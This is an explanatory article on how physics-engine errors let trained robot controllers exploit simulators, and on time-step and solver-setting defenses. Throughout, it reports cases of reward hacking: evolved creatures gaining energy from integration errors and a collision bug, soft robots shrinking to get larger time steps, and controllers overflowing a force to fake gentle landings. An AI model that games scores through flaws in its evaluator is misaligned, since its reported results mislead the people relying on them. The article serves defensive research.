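# Physics parameter randomization and stricter solver settings as defenses against simulator exploitation

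## How physics engines go wrong and how trained controllers come to depend on it

A physics engine is a program that computes how simulated bodies move, collide and slide. Robotics researchers use engines such as MuJoCo, PhysX, Bullet and Drake to train controllers, the programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Training on the robot itself is rarely practical. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to reach a stable gait, which would take months of continuous operation on hardware (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*). Simulation runs far faster than real time, and falls in simulation don't damage the robot.

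A physics engine only approximates physics, and in places the approximation is bad. For example, two bodies may sink into each other, and the engine may then push them apart with more energy than they had before the collision. An artifact is simulated motion or force that comes from the engine's errors. Simulator exploitation occurs when a controller earns its score from artifacts.

Two kinds of defense act on the engine itself. Stricter solver settings use smaller time steps and more computation on the contact forces in each step. Parameter randomization (also called dynamics or domain randomization) draws physical values such as friction and mass from a distribution during training, so that the controller cannot rely on any single version of the simulated world. The source of the error determines which defense can work.

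### One update of the engine

A physics engine advances the simulation in updates. Each update covers an interval of simulated time called the time step, h, which is often one or a few milliseconds. The controller acts less often, and the time between two of its actions is called the control interval. If the control interval is 20 milliseconds and h is 2 milliseconds, the controller holds each command for ten updates.

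Most engines in robotics share the same basic update, which Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, set out step by step. The engine starts with every force except contact: motor torques, gravity, and the inertial effects of swinging limbs. From these it computes the velocity that the bodies would have if they touched nothing:

v_free = v + h · M⁻¹(u − b)

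Here v is the current velocity, M holds the masses and inertias, u the motor torques, and b gravity together with the inertial effects.

The engine then runs collision detection. For each pair of nearby shapes, it computes the distance d between them, the points where they touch or nearly touch, and the direction in which the surfaces face each other. If d is negative, the shapes overlap, and the depth of the overlap is called the penetration.

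The contact solver then computes the forces that keep bodies from overlapping and make them stick or slide. In the standard textbook form it has to satisfy three rules at every contact. The non-penetration rule reads

0 ≤ (d/h + v_n) ⊥ f_n ≥ 0

where v_n is the speed at which the surfaces separate after the step, f_n is the force pressing them apart, and the sign ⊥ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero. In words: the shapes may not overlap at the end of the step, and they push on each other only if they end the step exactly in touch. Coulomb's law caps the friction force at the friction coefficient μ times f_n. And when a contact slides, friction has to point straight against the sliding.

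Contact forces are hard to compute because contacts affect one another. Pressing harder on one foot changes the load on the other. Projected Gauss–Seidel, a method that Bullet and PhysX use, goes through the contacts one at a time, adjusting each force while holding the others at their current values and limiting it to what friction allows. Each full pass is one solver iteration. The tolerance is the remaining error at which the solver may stop before using all its iterations. Newton's method, the default in MuJoCo, updates all contacts together and needs fewer iterations, but each takes more computation. Real-time applications typically start from the previous step's forces and stop after a fixed number of iterations, converged or not. If a method like projected Gauss–Seidel stops before converging, the forces are admissible but inaccurate, as Beker and colleagues point out.

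Integration finishes the update:

v_new = v_free + h · M⁻¹Jᵀf

x_new = x + h · v_new

The vector f contains the contact forces, the matrix Jᵀ converts them into forces on the robot's joints, and x is the position.

Correcting penetration can add energy to the simulation. A box falling at 2 metres per second moves 4 millimetres in a 2-millisecond step. Suppose the engine registers the contact only after the box has sunk 4 millimetres into the floor. To clear the overlap in one step, the box needs an upward speed of 2 metres per second. If the engine keeps that speed in the box's state, a box that should have stopped bounces up as fast as it fell. Engines such as Bullet therefore correct only a fraction of the penetration per step. With a fraction of 0.2, the box leaves at 0.4 metres per second, with 4 percent of its original kinetic energy. This error is modest for a single landing, but a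 walking robot could gain energy from it at every footstep.

The corrective speed depends on the depth of the overlap, not its cause, so a false report from collision detection can do much more damage. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) records one such case in PhysX, in which a can jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second.

### Why a search for reward ends up at the errors

In reinforcement learning the controller is a policy, a function from observations to actions with many adjustable numbers. Training runs the policy in the engine, adds up a reward such as distance walked, and adjusts the numbers so that actions which preceded high reward become more likely. Artificial evolution instead keeps the highest scorers in a population of controllers, makes randomly altered copies of them, and scores those. Both methods select only on the score, so a metre gained from a bad contact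 force counts as much as a metre gained by good footwork, unless the designer has added a penalty to distinguish them.

Training a policy can take billions of calls to the simulator, according to Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) in *Contact Models in Robotics*. At h = 2 milliseconds, a glitch that occurs once in ten million updates would appear about once every five and a half hours of simulated time. A person using the engine to check a design might never see it, or might ignore it, but a training run of a billion updates would encounter it about a hundred times.

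Once an episode gains reward from a glitch, training makes the actions that led to it more probable, so later episodes reach it more often. The search also reaches states that nobody would set up on purpose, such as a foot driven into the floor at full torque or a leg that reverses direction at every control interval. An engine can work well on all the scenes its users care about and still be badly wrong in those states. Simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s, and later ones from Nick Cheney, used such errors to move around.

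Better engines have not removed the hazard. *Physical AI* (2026), an October survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists three things that a policy can learn to exploit: overlap between bodies, spurious impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. According to the survey, which of these an optimizer can find depends on the time step, the collision geometry, the solver tolerance and the softness of the constraints (how far the engine lets a contact give under load). The survey offers this as practical guidance, without figures, but it is useful because it ties exploitation to settings that an engineer can change one at a time.

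### Four sources of error

Le Lidec and colleagues name three possible sources of error in this kind of simulation: inaccurate solutions to the contact problem, the limits of the contact model, and the discretization of time. Wrong parameter values are a fourth when the simulation is meant to match a particular robot.

**Integration error** arises because the engine advances time in discrete steps. It holds forces constant across each step and treats an impact in the middle of a step as if it happened at the step's boundary. Event-driven methods, which compute the moment of each impact, can be more accurate, but they are uncommon in robotics because of the computation they require. In an ordinary engine, the way to reduce this error is to use a smaller time step, h.

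**An unconverged contact solve** leaves forces that do not yet satisfy the engine's own rules. Le Lidec and colleagues produced this by stacking a 1,000-kilogram cube on a one-gram cube. The solvers that work contact by contact reached their limit of 10,000 iterations without converging, and the resulting motion was unrealistic. Newton's method and other solvers that treat all the contacts together handled the stack successfully. No robot has a mass ratio of a million to one, but accuracy improved as the two masses became more equal, so less extreme ratios can still cause smaller errors. Long lever arms and redundant contacts also slow convergence, and both are common in legged robots and robotic hands.

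**Faulty or simplified contact rules and geometry** are a different matter, because here the engine may solve its equations perfectly and still be wrong. Many engines alter the three contact rules to make them easier to solve:

- Some replace the circular limit on friction with a pyramid. Friction then depends on the direction of sliding, and in Le Lidec and colleagues' test a cube launched straight ahead drifted sideways.
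- MuJoCo and Drake drop a term from the equations, which turns the contact problem into one with a single, efficiently computable solution. A sliding box then rises slightly off the table while the table goes on pushing it.
- The same two engines add a softening term. A contact then sinks in proportion to its load and loses true static friction, so a pen held between two simulated fingers creeps downward however hard the fingers press.

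Physics engines can also get contact geometry wrong. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contact information in every test case. A contact solver cannot fix a wrong surface direction in its input.

**Wrong parameter values** are the most familiar problem. A mass may come from a design file that omits the cables, a friction coefficient may be a guess, or the real motor may respond later than the simulated one. Bao and colleagues stress the motors, which simulators often treat as perfect sources of torque. System identification addresses wrong values directly by fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real robot, but, as *Physical AI* points out, no choice of values can repair a model that leaves out the twisting of a cable or the give of a gripper pad.

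Integration error and an unconverged solve are numerical error, the difference between what the engine computes and the exact solution of its equations. Simplified rules, bad geometry and wrong parameters are model error, the difference between the engine's equations, shapes or values and the real system. Which defense can help depends on the type of error. Stricter computation brings the engine closer to the exact solution of its equations, so if those equations make a pen creep, a tighter tolerance only computes the creep more accurately. Randomizing friction can make an artifact less dependable, but only if the artifact changes with friction, and it does not make the integration more accurate.

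The two kinds of error are not always easy to separate. The sliding box rises off the table because of a simplified rule, and more solver iterations will not bring it down. But the height at which it hovers is hμ times the sliding speed, where h is the time step and μ is the friction coefficient, so halving the time step halves the gap. With h = 2 milliseconds, μ = 0.4 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 0.8 millimetres. Le Lidec and colleagues checked this by dragging a simulated cube across a plane and comparing its path with a reference run that used the exact contact rules and a time step of 0.01 milliseconds. The deviation was proportional to the time step, though they leave open whether the effect does real harm in robotics. A smaller time step can therefore sometimes fix what looks like a model error, and it is worth trying before rewriting a contact model.

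Bao and colleagues also note that solver approximations may amplify existing modeling errors, and that a badly tuned soft contact can exaggerate impact forces or remove energy that should stay in the system.

### What it means to depend on an artifact

Nearly every simulated robot touches some artifact. A foot that sinks half a millimetre into the floor is one, and usually nobody needs to care. The useful question is whether the score rests on it. An artifact-dependent policy is a trained controller that loses much of its score when the artifact is removed and the task is otherwise unchanged. To test for this, an experimenter freezes the policy, runs it in the original engine, runs it again from the same starting states in an engine without the artifact, and compares:

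relative loss = (score with artifact − score without) / score with artifact

Suppose a walker covers 100 metres in an engine where the floor wrongly returns extra energy. If it covers only 5 metres once that error is fixed, it depended on the error, but if it still covers 97, it did not. The definition sets no threshold, and cases in the middle are hard to interpret because few engine settings remove an artifact without changing anything else. A smaller time step, for example, changes every footfall a little, and that alone might make a policy with very delicate balance fall over.

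Artifact dependence is easy to confuse with poor transfer to a real robot, but either can occur without the other. *Physical AI* divides the gap between simulation and reality into four parts: the dynamics, the observations, the range of situations covered in training, and the criterion of success. Three of these have nothing to do with contact forces. A policy may fail on hardware because its camera images arrive late, or because it trained on a floor with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and then met one of 0.4. Training on the first floor doesn't make the policy dependent on an artifact, because a real floor can have a coefficient of 1.0. A policy that relies on a floor returning more energy than it receives does depend on an artifact, because no real floor can do that.

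A policy can also depend on an artifact when no robot is involved, for instance in a simulated benchmark, where the only harm is a meaningless score. Detecting this dependence does not require a robot either, and rerunning the policy with one engine setting changed is enough for a first check. A sim-to-sim test, which runs the policy in another engine or setting to see whether its behavior survives, can detect a wider range of dependencies. However, switching engines changes so many things at once that one cannot tell from a failure which change mattered.

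The table pairs each defense with the error that it targets.

| Defense | Error it targets | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller time step | Integration error, and contact-rule artifacts that shrink with h | Mostly numerical |
| More solver iterations, tighter tolerance | Unconverged contact solve | Numerical |
| More exact contact rules or collision shapes | Simplified or faulty contact rules and geometry | Model |
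| System identification | Wrong parameter values | Model |
| Parameter randomization | Parameter values that remain uncertain, and artifacts that need particular values | Mostly model |
| Randomizing the time step, contact model or engine | Artifacts peculiar to one setting or one engine | Both |

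## Smaller time steps

An engine that holds forces constant across a time step misses how they change as the bodies move. A stretched spring pulls less as it returns to its rest length, but the engine keeps applying the pull from the start of the step. Whether this adds or removes energy depends on the integrator, the rule that turns forces into new velocities and positions. A smaller time step h reduces the error either way, because the forces have less time to change.

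### An oscillator that gains energy

Explicit Euler is the simplest integrator. It updates the position with the old velocity and the velocity with the old force. For a mass on a spring with angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second), that gives

x_new = x + h · v

v_new = v − h · ω² · x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½v² + ½ω²x². If you insert the new values, the cross terms cancel, leaving

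E_new = E · (1 + (ωh)²)

Every step adds energy, wherever the mass is in its swing, so a smaller step slows the growth but doesn't stop it. At 5 swings per second (5 Hz), ω is 31.4 radians per second. With h = 10 milliseconds, each step adds almost 10 percent to the energy, which grows about 12,000-fold in one second. With h = 1 millisecond, it grows about 2.7-fold in one second, and with h = 0.1 milliseconds, it still grows by about 10 percent.

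Semi-implicit Euler differs from explicit Euler only in updating the position with the new velocity. The energy then rises and falls within each swing but doesn't drift, as long as ωh stays below 2. Above that limit, the motion grows without bound. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual gives the same bound as h ≲ 2/ω_max, where ω_max is the highest natural frequency in the model. MuJoCo doesn't implement explicit Euler, and featherstone, a small physics library, recommends it only for comparison and debugging. DART, another robotics engine, uses a semi-implicit scheme by default, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*.

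Implicit Euler uses the force at the end of the step, which the engine has to solve for. On the oscillator, it divides the energy at every step by 1 + (ωh)², the same factor by which the explicit method multiplies it. Fourth-order Runge–Kutta evaluates the forces four times per step and combines the results. The table shows the results of all four methods on the 5 Hz oscillator.

| Integrator | Energy over one second, h = 10 ms | Energy over one second, h = 1 ms |
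|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Grows 12,000-fold | Grows 2.7-fold |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Varies by up to a fifth, no drift | Varies by less than 2 percent, no drift |
| Implicit Euler | Shrinks 12,000-fold | Shrinks 2.7-fold |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | Loses about 0.1 percent | Practically unchanged |

Implicit Euler is the safer choice against exploitation because it removes energy that a controller could otherwise exploit. However, this phantom damping may make a simulated robot easier to balance than a real one. Runge–Kutta performs best in the table, and MuJoCo's developers found it better on energy-conserving systems even when the single-step methods used a time step four times smaller to equalize computation. But its accuracy depends on forces varying smoothly within each step, which they don't during a foot strike.

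Physics engines still have this kind of problem. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), the developers added a midpoint rule for freely rotating bodies in April 2026 that conserved kinetic energy to machine precision when no outside torque acted. They restricted it in May because it held outside forces constant across each time step, which made bodies gain energy at contacts and in fluids. In July they replaced it with a method that slightly damps tumbling bodies. An integrator that conserves energy in free motion can still add energy at contacts, which most robot tasks depend on.

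### A foot that lands between two updates

Contact creates energy in another way, because the engine checks for overlap only once per step. Suppose a 1-kilogram foot moves down at 2 metres per second onto a floor that behaves like an undamped spring with stiffness k = 20,000 newtons per metre. If the foot is just above the floor at one check, it travels a distance of vh before the next one. At h = 5 milliseconds that is 10 millimetres. A real spring would have slowed the foot over those 10 millimetres. The simulated foot reaches that depth at full speed, with the spring under it already compressed. The unearned energy in the spring is at most

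½k(vh)² = ½ · 20,000 · 0.01² = 1 joule

The foot arrived with 2 joules of kinetic energy, so this adds 50%. At h = 1 millisecond, the depth is 2 millimetres and the unearned energy is 0.04 joules. The unearned energy is proportional to the square of the time step, so a step five times smaller reduces it 25-fold. It is also proportional to the square of the foot's speed, which the policy controls, so a policy can raise the maximum unearned energy by stamping harder even when h is fixed.

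The integrator determines how much of this energy the foot keeps. If an engine computed the rest of the contact exactly, the foot would keep the whole joule and leave at 2.45 metres per second. With explicit Euler, the error grows, and the foot leaves at 5.75 metres per second with 16.5 joules. With semi-implicit Euler, errors during compression cancel most of the free energy, and the foot leaves with roughly 1.8 to 2.26 joules, depending on where it was at the last check before contact.

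Those gains and losses nearly average out over random landings, but a trained policy doesn't land at random. If it can time its footfalls relative to the engine's time steps, it can in principle gain about a quarter of a joule at each landing, and reinforcement learning would strengthen that timing as it does any behavior that raises reward. Damping in the contact, which this example leaves out, reduces the gain. The example also shows that a stable simulation can be inaccurate. This foot and floor have a natural frequency of 141 radians per second, so semi-implicit Euler remains stable up to a step of 14 milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds the simulation doesn't diverge or look obviously broken, but the energy can still be off by more than 10 percent per landing.

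### Swimmers that twitched and robots that shed cells

Both mechanisms appear in the older literature on artificial evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolved creatures surprised them.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. According to one account, when he tried to evolve swimming, the simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but could accumulate integration errors when motion was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy gained from these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Light parts are the easiest to shake fast, and the oscillator formula suggests why speed helped. With explicit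 Euler and a 10-millisecond step, doubling the frequency from 5 to 10 Hz raises the energy gain per step from 10 to 39 percent.

Sims's jumpers exploited a different error, a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. Lehman and colleagues report that patches ended both exploits and that the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that broke no physical laws, but they give no details of the patches. The finished simulator of 1994 had a better integrator, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that estimated its own error and adjusted the step size accordingly. The simulator also went back and shortened any step that would have left too deep a penetration. Its steps were typically between 7 and 33 milliseconds, which is long by current standards, so the improvement came more from the method and the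 error checks than from short steps.

The other account involves soft robots. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved such robots from several materials. The time step in a soft-body simulation should be short enough that a disturbance takes at least one step to cross the body's smallest element, according to *Mechanical Models II*, a chapter of the manual for the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth. To save computation, the simulator in Nick Cheney's soft-robot work estimated stability from the number of cells in the body. It treated creatures with more cells as less stable and gave them smaller time steps.

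Evolution selected creatures with only a few cells, which therefore got a large time step. With so long between updates, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the engine detected the collision. The engine then pushed them back up, which added energy. The creatures vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground without anything resembling a gait.

Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size of a creature, and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Each change blocks the exploit at a different point. Damping absorbs the energy after the engine has created it, the size limit stops creatures from getting a large time step by being small, and the new calculation reduces ground penetration. The size limit would not help against a creature that got a large step some other way, but the other two changes still could.

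If the learner can influence the step size, the step size becomes part of what it optimizes. Cheney's creatures could change the time step h by changing their bodies, because the engine computed h from the number of cells. That number is unrelated to how fast a cell hits the ground. Any rule that lengthens the step when a scene looks easy carries the same risk if its measure of easiness doesn't capture what makes the scene hard to simulate.

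### Letting the error set the step

Adaptive integration also varies the time step, but it chooses the step size using an estimate of the error. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, added it to MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors, calling the result DiffMJX. Two integrators of different accuracy compute the next state, and the difference between their results serves as the error estimate. The engine accepts the step if the estimate is below a threshold and otherwise tries again with a different step size. As a result, steps are long during free flight and short during a hard landing.

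They first simulated throwing simple shapes onto a surface. At MuJoCo's default step of 2 milliseconds and with stiff contacts, the final position oscillated rapidly as they varied the initial velocity, so a tiny change in the throw could shift it in either direction. They traced the oscillation to the discrete time steps. For a bouncing cube, adaptive stepping cut the error by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computation. When they ran many simulations in parallel, a contact in one didn't slow down the others.

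Paulus and colleagues wanted accurate gradients, the slopes that some training methods follow to improve a controller. But a false ripple in the landing position also affects methods that only compare scores, because they will favor throws that happen to sit on a peak. The researchers didn't test whether adaptive stepping stops policies from exploiting the engine, so that benefit is only inferred from the better accuracy.

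An adaptive engine still lets the learner influence h, because the learner chooses the motion, but unlike in Cheney's simulator, a violent motion shortens the step. The learner can still exploit errors below the threshold and errors that both integrators share. If the engine has a minimum step size or a cap on retries, a sufficiently violent motion could also make it reach that limit before the error falls below the threshold.

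Smaller steps also don't always fix gradients. In a toy model with perfectly elastic collisions, Paulus and colleagues found that the computed gradient pointed the wrong way at every step size. The score formed a sawtooth whose teeth sloped opposite to the overall trend. With the softer contacts that MuJoCo uses, a smaller step did reduce the error.

### How large a step can be

Kučera and Zimmermann (2026), in *Ostrich*, measured how large the time step can get before a simulation stops matching a real robot's motion. They drove a 106-kilogram three-wheeled vehicle over a wooden pallet 14.4 centimetres high, 14 times, at speeds from 0.12 to 2.05 metres per second. They then replayed the recorded wheel commands in three engines and compared the simulated paths with the real ones. They fitted each engine's main contact and motor parameters to four of the runs.

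On four of the other runs, they varied the time step h to find where the error exceeded twice its minimum. For MuJoCo, this happened at 2 milliseconds. A third engine, Newton's Semi-Implicit solver, which treats contacts as stiff springs, diverged beyond 0.5 milliseconds. Their own engine, Ostrich, stayed near its minimum error up to 100 milliseconds, 50 times MuJoCo's step. At the highest recorded speed, the vehicle travels 20 centimetres in that time.

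Ostrich can take such steps because it solves for the contact forces and the end-of-step positions together. It applies the non-penetration rule to the wheel's position at the end of the step, so it doesn't have to detect an overlap and then push the wheel out of it. This requires more computation per step.

These results come from a single wheeled robot that keeps nearly constant contact with the ground, and Ostrich models impacts without bounce. A running robot with hard footfalls would be a much tougher test. The test also used a recorded command sequence, whereas training steers a policy toward simulator errors that raise its reward. A step can therefore be as coarse as 0.1 seconds for reproducing ordinary driving, but a safe step for training could be considerably smaller.

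### Why hard contacts need small steps

Kučera and Zimmermann attribute MuJoCo's 2-millisecond limit in this test to the contact softness in their fitted model, so the limit isn't a fixed property of the engine. At 2 milliseconds, the time step approaches the contact's time constant.

In MuJoCo, a contact acts like a damped spring, and its time constant describes how quickly the spring corrects an overlap. A short time constant means a hard contact. According to the *Modeling* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the time constant should be at least twice the time step. Otherwise the contact may be too stiff for the integrator, and the simulation can become unstable. The engine enforces this limit unless the user turns off a setting named refsafe. The default time constant is 20 milliseconds, which allows steps of up to 10 milliseconds. With critical damping (just enough to prevent oscillation), the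 springy floor in the earlier example would have a time constant of about 7 milliseconds, which would limit the step to about 3.5 milliseconds.

The time constant also determines how far a resting body sinks into the floor. If the contact's impedance d (its ability to generate force, on a scale from 0 to 1) is constant, the depth is

r = a · (1 − d) · T² · ζ²

where a is the acceleration the body would have without the contact, T is the time constant and ζ is the damping ratio. For a body under gravity with d = 0.95, ζ = 1 and the default T of 20 milliseconds, r is about 0.2 millimetres. With a step of 2 milliseconds, T can go down to 4 milliseconds, and the depth falls to 0.008 millimetres. Since the smallest allowed T is proportional to h, halving the step permits contacts that sink only a quarter as far.

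Halving h while leaving the time constant at 20 milliseconds gives a more accurate simulation of the same soft floor. Making the floor harder requires lowering the time constant too. Raising h above 10 milliseconds with the default contact makes the floor softer, because the engine enforces a lower limit on the time constant. Results from large steps can then differ both because the simulation is less accurate and because the floor is softer.

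Motors can also be too stiff for the time step, h. Many policies command joint positions, and a simulated servo turns the position error into a torque through a gain, k_p. If an engine treats that torque as an external force, as MuJoCo's older integrators do, the joint becomes unstable once h²k_p exceeds the inertia, according to Kučera and Zimmermann. For an inertia of 0.01 kilogram square metres, the limit on the gain is 2,500 newton-metres per radian at a step of 2 milliseconds, but only 100 at 10 milliseconds. A policy that can set its own gains can exceed this limit, which gives it another way to exploit the integrator.

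In September 2026 MuJoCo's developers introduced an integrator named discrete that removes much of this restriction. It includes the stiffness of springs, servos and contacts in the solve, and contacts remain stable at any time step. A contact too stiff for the step would still rebound on impact, so by default the engine replaces it with the stiffest spring that doesn't bounce. This adds damping, which increases as the step gets longer relative to the time constant. The added damping is worth accepting in a defense against free energy, though the integrator is new and MuJoCo lists it as under active development.

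### What a smaller step leaves wrong

A smaller step leaves most model error in place, as the pallet experiment illustrates for friction. Kučera and Zimmermann tested each engine, at a step within its accurate range, on ten runs they had kept out of the fitting. The average errors were 0.21 metres for Ostrich, 0.27 for the spring-based engine and 0.32 for MuJoCo. The engines' steps differed by a factor of up to 200, yet all three went wrong on the runs with a lot of turning. The real vehicle's response to a turning command varied from run to run and correlated with speed, but a friction model with one constant coefficient can reproduce only one response. The researchers therefore blame the friction model that the engines share, and reducing h would not add the missing dependence on speed.

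Smaller time steps don't correct errors in the robot's shape or mass either. If a robot's collision shape extends 5 millimetres below the real foot, the simulated foot touches down 5 millimetres early at every step size. A robot model that is 10 percent too light accelerates about 11 percent too fast under the same force, and reducing h only makes the computation of that acceleration more precise.

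Shorter time steps also don't fix some programming errors. In 1997, Robert Feldt, another contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which the scoring counted as a very gentle landing. The way to fix such an error is to repair the force calculation. With shorter steps, any controller that could still produce such a large force would still cause the overflow.

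## More solver iterations and tighter tolerances

Even with a short time step, the engine must solve for the contact forces at each step, and many solvers stop before they converge. More iterations and a tighter tolerance reduce the remaining error.

Leave friction aside at first, and suppose that nothing overlaps yet. Let f_i be the force that presses the surfaces apart at contact i, and w_i the speed at which they separate at the end of the step. A force at one contact also changes the speeds at others, so the two are linked by

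w = A · f + b

Here b holds the separation speeds without any contact force, and A_ij is the change in speed at contact i per unit of force at contact j. At every contact the solver needs

w_i ≥ 0,  f_i ≥ 0,  w_i · f_i = 0

This is the non-penetration rule again, applied to all the contacts at once. Coulomb's limit on friction comes on top of it.

The equations would be easy to solve if one knew in advance which contacts push and which separate. Twenty contacts allow about a million combinations, so practical solvers don't try them all.

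### Two stacked blocks

Projected Gauss–Seidel corrects one contact at a time:

f_i ← max(0, f_i − w_i / A_ii)

This sets w_i to zero as long as the other forces don't change, and the max prevents pulling forces. Correcting the next contact usually introduces a small error at the previous one, so the solver needs more passes.

Take a block of mass m₁ on the floor with a block of mass m₂ on top, both at rest. Let f₁ be the force from the floor and f₂ the force between the blocks. One pass consists of two updates:

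f₁ ← m₁ · g + f₂

f₂ ← f₁ · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Each pass first updates f₁ to stop the lower block from sinking under its current load, then updates f₂ to give both blocks the same speed. With two 1-kilogram blocks and g = 10 metres per second squared, the correct values are f₁ = 20 newtons and f₂ = 10 newtons. If both forces start at zero, the first pass gives 10 and 5, and the second gives 15 and 7.5. Every pass multiplies the error in f₂ by m₂ / (m₁ + m₂). This factor is 0.5 here, but it would be 0.9 if the upper block weighed 9 kilograms.

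| Passes | f₂ with a 1 kg upper block | Remaining error, 1 kg | Remaining error, 9 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 N | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.5 N | 25% | 81% |
| 4 | 9.4 N | 6.3% | 66% |
| 8 | 9.96 N | 0.4% | 43% |

Eight passes are plenty for the equal blocks, but they supply only 51 of the 90 newtons the heavy block needs, so both blocks end the step moving down into the floor.

Many engines reduce this problem by starting the solver from the previous step's forces. For a stack that stays at rest, the solver then converges over several time steps, even if it doesn't converge within any single step. This helps much less when the load changes abruptly, such as when a foot lands.

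### Solving all the contacts together

Newton-type methods treat the contacts as one system. Macklin, Erleben and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics*, replace the three conditions at each contact with a single equation that holds exactly when they do. The simplest version is

min(w_i, f_i) = 0

The method approximates all these equations by straight lines at the current guess, solves the linear system, and repeats from the new guess. It is called non-smooth because the function min has a kink where its arguments are equal. On the two blocks, it finds the exact forces in at most two steps, whatever the masses, because the remaining equations are linear once it treats both contacts as pushing.

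Macklin and colleagues compared ways of solving that linear system. In one test, they stacked boxes weighing from 8 to 32,768 kilograms, with the heavier ones on top. The boxes sank deep into one another with Gauss–Seidel but stayed apart with the conjugate residual method, which updates all the unknowns together. A self-supporting arch also stood with the conjugate residual method but eventually collapsed with Gauss–Seidel, even at hundreds of iterations.

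Newton-type methods usually check that each step reduces the error. With friction, this check often made the solver stall, so Macklin and colleagues dropped it and took 75 percent of every proposed step. That let the error rise temporarily, so a solver that stops during a rise can return a worse answer than it had a step earlier.

### What an unconverged solve looks like in training

The most visible symptom is residual overlap. Suppose the engine runs eight passes per step on the 9-kilogram stack, starts each solve from zero force, and uses a time step of h = 2 milliseconds. If nothing corrected the overlap, the stack would sink at a steady 15 millimetres per second. If the engine corrects a fifth of the overlap per step, the stack comes to rest about 0.15 millimetres deep. With a 100-kilogram block on top, the depth is 2.4 millimetres, enough to affect a robot that has to fit parts together.

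Feet can creep for the same reason. If the solver underestimates the normal force, it also underestimates the friction limit. After one pass on the equal blocks, f₂ is 5 newtons instead of 10. With μ = 0.5, the friction limit is then 2.5 newtons instead of 5, and a sideways push of 4 newtons slides a block that should stay still. A policy might use that to shuffle a loaded foot forward without lifting it.

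Whether joints can stretch depends on how the engine stores the robot. For articulated robots, MuJoCo and PhysX store joint angles and compute limb positions from them, so a hinge can't come apart. Other engines store every body separately and use the same solver to compute extra forces that hold the joints together. *Solver Comparison*, a page in the manual for NVIDIA's robot-learning framework Isaac Lab, lists the experimental solver Kamino as working this way. In such an engine, the solver converges badly on a heavy torso above light feet, as it does on the stack, and a leg can lengthen under load. Macklin and colleagues saw a related failure in a flexible beam made of 16 jointed pieces of 3 grams each, which stayed softer than specified even after hundreds of Gauss–Seidel iterations.

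When the solver runs a fixed number of iterations, the error is largest in scenes that converge slowly, and the policy's actions partly determine which scenes occur. The policy can wedge a light object under a heavy one or brace several limbs at once. If the resulting overlap or creep increases reward, training will favor those states.

In PhysX, contact can change how many iterations the solver runs. According to NVIDIA's *Simulation*, a chapter of the PhysX manual, the engine groups touching bodies and gives each group the highest iteration count set for any member. A robot that touches an object with a higher count therefore gets a more accurate solve until it lets go. Giving every body the same count prevents this. The problem doesn't arise on a graphics processor, where the whole scene forms one group.

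### Iteration caps and tolerances

A solver with both a cap on passes and a tolerance stops at whichever it reaches first. Suppose the cap is 50 and the tolerance, measured as relative error in f₂, is one part in a million. The equal blocks meet the tolerance after 20 passes. Tightening the tolerance to one part in a hundred million adds seven passes, and raising the cap to 500 changes nothing.

With the 9-kilogram block, by contrast, the solver would need 132 iterations to meet even the looser tolerance, so it stops at its limit of 50 with an error of 0.5 percent. Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter gives exactly the same forces, because the solver still stops at 50. Anyone who tightens a tolerance and sees no change in behavior should therefore check how many iterations the solver used before concluding that solver error is harmless.

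MuJoCo's default tolerance is 10⁻⁸, according to the documentation of Newton, a physics engine that can run MuJoCo's solver. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* gives the default limit as 100 iterations. In Isaac Lab, the default tolerance is 10⁻⁶ for MJWarp, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors.

A tolerance can also be tighter than the arithmetic allows. Macklin and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits, and calculated the smallest error their solver could reach with them. In most of their tests, the error levelled off near the predicted value. A tolerance below that level only makes the solver run to its iteration cap. Genesis, another robotics engine, accounts for this limit with a default tolerance of 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻⁸ in 64-bit.

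PhysX has no global tolerance, so its users can only change the iteration counts. The defaults are four position iterations, which correct both overlap and velocity, and one velocity iteration, which corrects velocity alone. NVIDIA suggests reconsidering the set-up if a scene seems to need more than 30. An example for contact-rich manipulation in Isaac Lab's *PhysX Configuration* keeps position iterations between 8 and 64. In practice, users usually have more reason to lower the counts than to raise them, since NVIDIA's *Simulation Performance Guide* recommends lowering them for speed as far as acceptable fidelity allows.

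Isaac Lab's default PhysX solver, Temporal Gauss–Seidel, divides each time step into as many substeps as there are position iterations and makes one pass in each. Going from 4 to 16 iterations therefore also makes the substeps four times shorter. If an artifact disappears, one can't tell whether better convergence or finer time resolution removed it.

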